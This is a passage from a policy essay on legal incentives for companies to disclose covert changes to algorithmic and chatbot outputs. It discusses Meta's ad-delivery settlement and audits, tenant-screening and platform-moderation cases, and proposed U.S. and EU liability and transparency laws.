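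The variance is the gap between audience and baseline. Meta calculates it by adding up the differences between each group's two shares and dividing by two. Suppose women account for 55 percent of the baseline but 40 percent of the ad's impressions (the times Meta showed it). Men's share also differs by 15 points, so the variance is (15 + 15) ÷ 2, or 15 percent.

Bids matter because ads compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen. Meta ranks them by

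total value = bid × chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

In a hypothetical example, an ad has a bid of 2, a 3 percent chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01. Its value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it loses to a rival worth 0.08. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.25, the ad's value rises to 0.085 and it wins.

The software that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. Meta was therefore making a correction that could expose another company to a disparate treatment claim. The settlement gave Meta some protection because the Justice Department released its existing claims and agreed not to bring a related housing suit during the term, but private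 claimants made no such agreement.

### Targets, results and an outside test

In a January 2023 letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set the shares of housing ads that had to stay within variances of 10 percent and 5 percent. The targets rose in three steps that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions and draws on Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, 2024).

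| Variance limit | First target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly Meta's figures. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also tested the method on made-up users and ads. The random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy raised the average variance in this data from 5.0 to 6.7 percent, so on the whole it made Meta look worse. But the noise could badly distort the figure for a single ad. Over 30 runs on the same data, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent.

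In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without relying on Meta's totals. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as a hair product, golf and university courses, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it.

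The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, which makes those ads look better in the comparison. But the raw shares also changed a lot. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the hair product ad's impressions without the system and about 43 to 44 percent with it.

They then declared the same ad as an employment or credit ad. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to both categories in 2023 but hadn't published targets for them. Black users now received 55 to 60 percent of the impressions, which is closer to the result without VRS. This was one ad shown to three audiences, so it is weak evidence about Meta's job ads in general. Still, it suggests that VRS worked much better where Meta had to meet public targets under court supervision.

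Publishing the targets also let critics find gaps in them. Meta had to balance impressions, not people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. Small and large ads also counted equally. Using nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that by exempting only the largest ads, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving 78.9 percent of impressions uncorrected. They did not show that Meta had done this.

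### Who could see Meta's change, and what happened in 2026

The public could learn that VRS existed and could work out roughly what rule it followed from a technical paper and the targets. The agreement also required Meta to post a statement summarizing its obligations. Advertisers learned much less about their own ads. In the experiments, VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10 percent and raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12 percent, but Meta didn't tell advertisers how it had adjusted their bids. Guidehouse received no cost data. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) concludes that outsiders can't fully audit the system because Meta provides too little data.

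Users got no notice that VRS had affected which ads they saw. A label on the ad would not have helped the people with the most at stake, who never saw the apartment ad at all. The settlement required Meta to keep active housing ads in a library that anyone could search, and to take reasonable steps to tell users about it. People could then find ads that the software hadn't chosen for them.

The agreement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta's duty to run the system and the court's power to enforce that duty lasted only for the term, and nothing in the agreement required Meta to announce a shutdown. *Into the Unknown*, a paper from May 2026, describes VRS as still operating. On July 9, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Meta still required US advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads. But the declaration also triggers limits on targeting,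 so the requirement doesn't prove that VRS is still running.

The official sources don't settle the matter. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), a Meta vice president promised to keep posting reviewer reports, but the page hasn't been updated since December 2023 and doesn't mention the expiry. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reports, the last from October 2024. At one every four months, about ten were due by the end of the term. Guidehouse may have written the others, since the agreement required it to send reports to Meta and the department but not to publish them.

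An outsider could still find out whether the system is on by repeating the study by Imana and colleagues, who published their data. They spent $20 on each ad, so running all 36 pairs of ads again would cost about $1,440 in advertising.

Chatbot developers could publish targets too, as long as they can count what they are trying to change. For a filter against false accusations, a developer could report the share of known falsehoods the filter blocks and the share of harmless answers it blocks by mistake. The *Concord* stipulation bars Anthropic from materially weakening its guardrails but gives the public no such number to check. A target would work less well for political slant, because people would disagree about which answers to count.

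### SafeRent and the missing score

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of her rent. The landlord's agent turned her down because of her score. In a class action filed in 2022, she and other plaintiffs argued that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers.

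SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million. A federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, in the cases the settlement covers, SafeRent cannot show landlords a score for applicants with vouchers or recommend whether to accept them. If it develops a new score for these applicants, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it first. SafeRent can still send landlords an applicant's background records, and landlords can still reject applicants based on those records.

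A landlord who is used to seeing a score will notice when it is missing, but the applicant may not, because the report goes to the landlord. Federal credit reporting law requires a landlord who rejects her because of the report to tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She can then ask for a free copy, but it may not explain why there is no score.

SafeRent could instead have agreed to add points to every voucher holder's score. Landlords would have kept relying on a number whose meaning had changed, and anyone who hadn't read the settlement might not have known. Withholding the score avoids that problem, much as a chatbot's refusal misleads people less than a rewritten answer. But a missing fact is harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than a missing score is in a screening report, because the report has a regular place for the score.

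### Too little notice in Amsterdam, too much in Sweden

In October 2023, the Dutch technology researcher Danny Mekić learned that other people were having trouble finding his account on X. The company had restricted the account's visibility without telling him, after he shared a post about a European proposal to combat child sexual abuse material. X's first replies to his questions didn't explain what had happened. It later said its systems had wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation.

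The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić in two cases in July 2024. In one, it held that X had broken its contract with him as a paying subscriber and had failed to give him the explanation required by the EU's Digital Services Act. His compensation for the lost service was less than €2. In the other, brought under the GDPR, the court ordered X to give him information about the automated decision, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. Continuing to withhold the information would therefore have cost X far more than the restriction itself. These are trial court rulings, so other courts need not follow them.

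Google got into legal trouble in Sweden partly for notifying website owners when it removed search results. Europeans can ask a search engine to remove certain results that appear when someone searches for their name. When Google removed one, it told the website's owner which page was affected. The owner could then move the page to a new address, where Google would find it again.

In March 2020, Sweden's data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor (about €7 million) for these notices to website owners and for failing to remove some results properly. The authority said Google had no legal basis for notifying the owners, and that mentioning the practice on the request form could discourage people from requesting removals. On Google's first appeal, in November 2020, a Stockholm court upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine to 52 million kronor. Spain's authority took a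 similar view in 2022, when it fined Google €10 million, partly for passing removal requests to a research archive called Lumen.

The rulings are compatible because the notices would have gone to different people. Mekić wanted to know about a restriction on his own account, whereas Google was telling website owners about someone else's privacy request. A developer that blocks a name at a person's request can therefore cite the Swedish decision as a good reason not to identify that person. This is a better legal argument for secrecy than the fear of creating evidence, because the disclosure itself could be unlawful.

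But the argument doesn't justify hiding the filter, since a general notice that some answers are restricted wouldn't identify anyone. ChatGPT's error message didn't protect the people on the filter's list any better than such a notice would have, because users worked out the names anyway.

### Whether Article 17 reaches a chatbot

The provision that X violated, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. If a hosting service restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments, and suspending an account or part of the service. The user must receive the statement no later than the moment the restriction begins, and it must cover:

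- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, and whether the company used automated tools
- the law or contract term that the company relied on
- how to challenge the decision

The duty applies only if the company has the user's electronic contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive bulk commercial content. Where it applies, it nearly requires all three levels of disclosure, because the user learns that a restriction exists, which rule it enforces and when it has taken effect.

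Article 17 doesn't fit ordinary chatbot answers well, because the developer's model generates them. When OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from naming Brian Hood, it wasn't restricting anything that Hood or the person asking about him had posted. The article fits better when users publish their own content through the developer's service, such as a custom chatbot listed in a public directory. If the developer quietly lowered that chatbot's ranking for breaking the service's rules, the chatbot's creator would be in much the same position as Mekić.

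Prompts are harder to classify. A user supplies the prompt, and the developer usually stores it in her chat history. If the developer decides that her prompts break its usage rules and sends them to a weaker model, she could argue that it has suspended part of the service because of content she provided. The developer could reply that it stores chats only to answer them, and that changing models suspends nothing. That reply seems strong if the developer switches models for a single message, but weaker if it quietly keeps a paying customer on a worse model for a month.

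Many chatbots also search the web, and the Digital Services Act imposes additional duties, such as risk assessments and audits, on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those duties wouldn't by themselves bring a chatbot under Article 17, which applies only to hosting services.

Even a generous reading of Article 17 would not cover most people affected by covert changes to model outputs. The article requires a company to give a statement of reasons to the person whose content it restricted, not to the audience. People who searched X for Mekić and didn't find him had no right to an explanation, and a chatbot's users are usually in the same position.

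### Which arrangements make hiding more expensive

Each of these arrangements affects a different part of a developer's decision. In the earlier invented example, the developer would hide a change if the chance of discovery were 20 percent and disclose it if the chance were 50 percent. An outside reviewer with good access could raise the chance from 20 to 50 percent. A reviewer that sees only the company's own totals, as Guidehouse did, raises it by less.

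Published targets also increase the chance of discovery, because outsiders know what to test for. Imana and colleagues could compare Meta's housing ads with a 10 percent limit because the limit was public. The order in the Ultraman case required the platform to prevent infringing images but, as reported, set no public failure rate that an outsider could measure.

Notice to the person affected works even if nobody is running tests, but only if the law entitles that person to it. Mekić could use Article 17 because X had restricted his account. A rejected tenant learns something from the notice that credit reporting law requires. A reader who gets an incomplete answer from a chatbot has no equivalent right under these laws.

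A court's continuing power mainly raises the penalty, since a company that breaks an order risks sanctions as well as bad publicity. That power usually expires. If the reviewer's reports and the court's supervision end on the same day, the chance of discovery and the penalty both fall, giving the company its best opportunity to undo the change quietly. A settlement could prevent this with little effort by requiring the company to say publicly, when the term ends, whether it is keeping the system.

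## Laws that offer protection in return for disclosure

Meta's settlement bound one company for a few years. A law can change the incentives for every developer at once, and it can reward disclosure as well as punish concealment. In the earlier invented example, announcing a change would cost the developer $1.2 million, while hiding it would carry an expected penalty of $0.6 million. The table shows how much a law would have to change each term, with the others held constant, before the developer preferred to disclose.

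| What the law changes | Example | Value now | Value at which the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | Compulsory outside audits | 20% | Above 40% |
| Penalty for hiding | Fines for undisclosed changes | $3 million | Above $6 million |
| Use of the announcement as evidence | A rule that keeps announcements from juries | $0.5 million | None, because even zero isn't low enough |
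| Credit for openness | Immunity for developers that publish | $0.8 million | Above $1.4 million |

Immunity can do more than the last row shows, because it can also remove the two costs that come from claimants ($1.4 million in the example), though only for the claims it covers. If it covered less than about 43 percent of claims and brought no other benefit, the developer would still hide the change.

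### The RISE Act

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. Under the bill, a developer that published how its model was meant to behave would be immune from civil suits over certain errors.

The immunity covers errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe the client a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to check a dose, follows its wrong answer and injures a patient. The patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. If the patient had asked the chatbot directly, the developer would have no immunity.

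The RISE Act would not have barred the claims of Brian Hood, Mark Walters or Adam Raine's parents, because no licensed professional was using ChatGPT to serve a client. Ordinary users could still benefit from the bill because the documents it requires would be public. A developer that wanted immunity when medical professionals use its product would have to show everyone else how the same product works.

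To qualify, the developer must provide:

- a public model card, which describes the sources of training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors
- a public model specification, which includes the system prompt, any other text or images that the product receives and the user can't see, any constitution used in training, and the instructions to human raters
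- clear documentation for professionals about known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable uses

The developer must publish the first two before release and keep them current.

The specification would reveal several kinds of covert changes to outputs. Words that software adds to a user's prompt would presumably count as text the user can't see, and the instructions to raters would show what the developer wanted from fine-tuning. The bill is less clear about output filters and routing. It defines a specification as text or "configuration instructions" that set the product's base behavior, which might include a list of blocked names but not the software that applies it. The bill also doesn't require a notice on individual answers, so users would know that changes exist and could read much of the rule behind them, but they wouldn't know when a change had affected the answer they were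 reading.

A developer may black out only trade secrets that are unrelated to the product's safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing.

The immunity never covers recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer can also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails, but only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline. The injured patient would have to show that the doctor would have acted differently if the developer had published the change, which is hard if the doctor never read the specification. Another clause requires the developer to maintain the documents "continuously", so a court might read the bill more strictly and hold that an outdated specification forfeits the immunity altogether. The bill would still allow claims under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation,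 so publishing a false specification would be risky.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and said that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports reservations from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project: developers could forgo the protection and keep their specifications secret, 30 days might be too long to wait for an update, and companies might redact too much.

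The first reservation is the most serious for covert output shaping, because the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. The second matters because a developer can add lines to a prompt and remove them within days, as xAI did with Grok's. Under a 30-day rule, such lines could be gone before the developer had to publish them.

Congress has shown little interest in the bill. AIP's bill-tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but that date passed without a vote, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

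### Mandatory disclosure and the proposals of 2026

A legislature can close the gap Kokotajlo identified by making disclosure compulsory. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a statute to do this. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would require a developer to publish a specification if it made a language model primarily for children, or if it had at least 25 million monthly US users and minors might foreseeably use its products. The developer would also have to keep a public archive of earlier versions, with a log of each significant amendment, the reason for it and the date it took effect.

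A log like that would be unusually useful for establishing motive, because the developer would have to give its reason in writing. The reason might be vague, but Ball's draft would treat a violation of the publication rules as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC could punish with civil penalties. The draft offers no immunity in return, but it would stop states for three years from imposing new duties on how developers build and release models in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and disclosure.

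The main transparency bill before Congress in late 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. It would make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow those plans. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the bill would not cover a filter that blocks a mayor's name. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has sponsors from both parties and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

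Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would help third parties sue when a developer's AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor). A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The *AI LEAD Act*, an earlier proposal from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would create a federal right to sue and classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

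Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state proposals for safe harbors, which would protect companies that follow practices such as the AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidelines. A company can follow those guidelines and keep careful internal records without telling users that it has changed an answer.

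The Trump administration has demanded disclosure without offering anything in return. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior figures prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences. Other developers could conclude that it is dangerous to disclose incidents late, or to disclose them at all.

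A safe harbor is worth little to developers without a realistic threat of liability. Eastland's legal experts consider it unsettled whether developers or users are responsible for much of the harm that AI agents cause. If a developer expects courts to reject most claims, immunity saves it little more than legal fees, but a developer facing claims that would cost it $5 million a year has a strong reason to publish its system prompt in exchange for immunity. A law that makes lawsuits easier, like the AI LEAD Act, could therefore make the RISE Act's bargain much more attractive to developers, though injured people would also give up more under it.

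### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) uses the burden of proof to encourage disclosure. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

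The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover a damaged reputation, copied lyrics or discrimination by itself, so it matters mainly for cases like *Raine*.

Suppose a family in Vienna sues because a chatbot encouraged their son's suicide:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence, such as his chat history, to make the claim plausible.
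2. At the family's request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. This could include old system prompts and records of changes to the safeguards.
3. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.
4. If the developer doesn't produce the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The developer can try to prove otherwise.
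5. The family must still show that the defect caused the death, though the court presumes this too if the harm is typical of the defect.

A court can discourage a developer from withholding evidence by presuming a defect when it does. In a hypothetical case, a family has a $10 million claim and a 60 percent chance of proving causation. Without the developer's records, the family has a 40 percent chance of proving a defect, so the developer's expected cost is $2.4 million. With the records, that chance rises to 80 percent and the expected cost to $4.8 million. Under ordinary rules of proof, the developer would therefore save $2.4 million by withholding them. If the court presumes a defect and the developer can't rebut the presumption, the expected cost of withholding the records is $6 million, which is more than the $4.8 million expected cost of disclosing them.

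A developer might respond by keeping fewer records. The directive reduces the benefit of doing so, because a court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce, so an unannounced change can itself lead to liability.

But the directive doesn't require the developer to tell its other users anything, and the court may keep what the family learns confidential. The directive raises the penalty for secrecy only after someone is suspicious enough to sue. The EU dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. That proposal would have made it easier to get evidence in some fault-based claims, which the product rules don't cover.

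Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so the family's rights may at first depend on where they sue.

### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

Medicine offers better evidence than AI on whether disclosure invites lawsuits. Hospitals long feared that a doctor who admitted a mistake would give the patient a reason to sue and evidence for the trial. But in 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began investigating injuries and telling patients what it had found. It apologized and offered compensation when it judged the care unreasonable. Otherwise, it explained why it considered the care reasonable and defended itself.

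Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, used data from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims from before and after the program was fully in place.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
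| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly liability costs fell by about 59 percent. The program didn't produce the surge in lawsuits that hospitals feared, but the study can't show that it caused the decline, because there was no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without negotiating with an outside insurer.

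A 2018 study led by Kachalia compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with peer hospitals. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs than their peers, and none saw its liability get worse. The evidence is therefore stronger that hospitals can admit errors without large losses than that admitting errors saves money.

By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested these laws with a national insurer's records, which covered 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty over eight years. Apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average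 payment for surgeons.

The likely reason is that an apology can tell a patient something she didn't know. A patient usually notices when an operation goes wrong, but she may never learn that a doctor overlooked a test result. A law that keeps the apology from the jury doesn't stop her from hiring a lawyer, who can then find other evidence.

The study covers only one specialty, and the insurer's claims records don't show which doctors had apologized. Most apology laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. An earlier study, Ho and Liu's *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), found that apology laws could speed up settlements, and that payments and delays fell most in severe cases.

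Comparing Michigan with the apology laws is still useful for thinking about AI. An apology law, like the federal rule on later repairs, only limits the use of disclosure as evidence. Michigan combined disclosure with an investigation and an offer of money, which gave patients a reason not to sue. If a chatbot defamed someone, its developer could do the same by telling that person what went wrong, how it had changed the chatbot's answers, and what it would pay.

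The hospital approach to disclosure works less well for model changes that affect every user. A hospital speaks privately to one patient whose injury it has investigated, while a developer publishes a release note to millions of people without knowing what losses they suffered. The release note can also help people evade a safeguard, which is not a risk when a hospital discloses an error to a patient.

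### Empty paperwork, immunity and secrets

Developers might comply with a disclosure law by publishing documents that reveal very little. As a warning, Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance allowed operators to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. A specification could likewise list hundreds of harmless instructions and describe the important one as "additional safeguards". The America First Policy Institute, which favors compulsory publication, concedes that even the companies that publish such documents omit the detail needed to check whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

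A law can reduce this problem by requiring statements that outsiders can test. "We restrict some answers about people" is almost impossible to disprove. "Since March 3, we have blocked accusations of crime against private individuals unless a court record supports them" gives a tester a date and a rule to check. That detail also gives claimants more to use in court. The institute lists this as an advantage because published policies would help courts decide defamation and negligence claims. A developer's lawyer would consider it a disadvantage, which is a reason to offer some protection to developers that must publish detailed policies.

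Immunity more obviously harms the injured person. Under the RISE Act, the patient who received the wrong dose could recover damages only from the doctor, who might have acted reasonably and so owe nothing. Publishing a limitation doesn't correct it, and the developer would have less reason to make the product more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues found the same weakness in making only the expert liable.

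Legislators could offer less than full immunity. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. A law could also spare developers punitive damages for faults they had promptly disclosed, while still requiring them to compensate injured people. This protection would be worth less to developers than immunity, so it would persuade fewer of them to disclose faults, but it would also take less away from injured people.

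Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold system prompts than to withhold training methods. xAI publishes Grok's prompt and Anthropic publishes much of Claude's, and this doesn't seem to have hurt either company. Ball's draft handles disputed redactions better than the RISE Act does, because it requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy for five years. A court could then check whether a redacted line contained a trade secret.

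The risk that disclosure will help people misuse a model is harder to dismiss, and the RISE Act handles it badly. The Act lets a developer withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety. Even if publishing an instruction about biological weapons would help someone get around it, the developer would have to publish the wording or give up the immunity. Ball's draft allows redactions for cybersecurity, public safety and national security, which is sensible but easy to abuse. A developer could call almost any embarrassing filter a safety measure, and the public couldn't check whether that was true.

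### Showing the details to an auditor

An auditor could check what a developer discloses. The developer would announce each significant change and describe its rule in general terms, and would give the auditor the exact prompts, blocklists, routing rules and change log. The auditor would then report publicly whether the description was accurate and whether each redaction had a good reason, without revealing the details.

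This changes two terms in the developer's calculation. In the invented example, if keeping the exact wording private cuts the loss from evasion from $0.6 million to $0.1 million, disclosure costs $0.7 million. The developer then prefers disclosure once the chance of discovery passes about 23 percent, instead of 40 percent, so an audit that raised the chance from 20 to 25 percent would be enough to make the developer disclose.

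An audit's result depends on what the auditor can see and who pays for it. Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the totals it checked. The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, though the developer could still pay for the audit. The largest developers would also need reviews by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Verifiers would have a reason to look closely, because one could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that an earlier draft also shielded verifiers from liability, which would have left loss of the license as the main penalty for carelessness.

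Congress could extend such audits from catastrophic risks to ordinary output shaping, but it would have to decide whether claimants can obtain the auditor's report. Granting access would give developers reason to tell the auditor as little as possible, while denying it could let them use the audit to hide evidence. A 2005 federal law provides a workable compromise in American medicine. Hospitals can report errors to patient safety organizations, and the analysis they prepare for that purpose is generally privileged, but the patient's original medical records are not. An equivalent rule for AI would protect the auditor's conclusions and leave the filter list, the old prompts and the date of each change open to discovery.

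Even with a good audit, a user wouldn't know that a filter had removed something from the answer she received. The developer could add a short notice without revealing the filter's wording, and the auditor could test whether the notice appears when it should.
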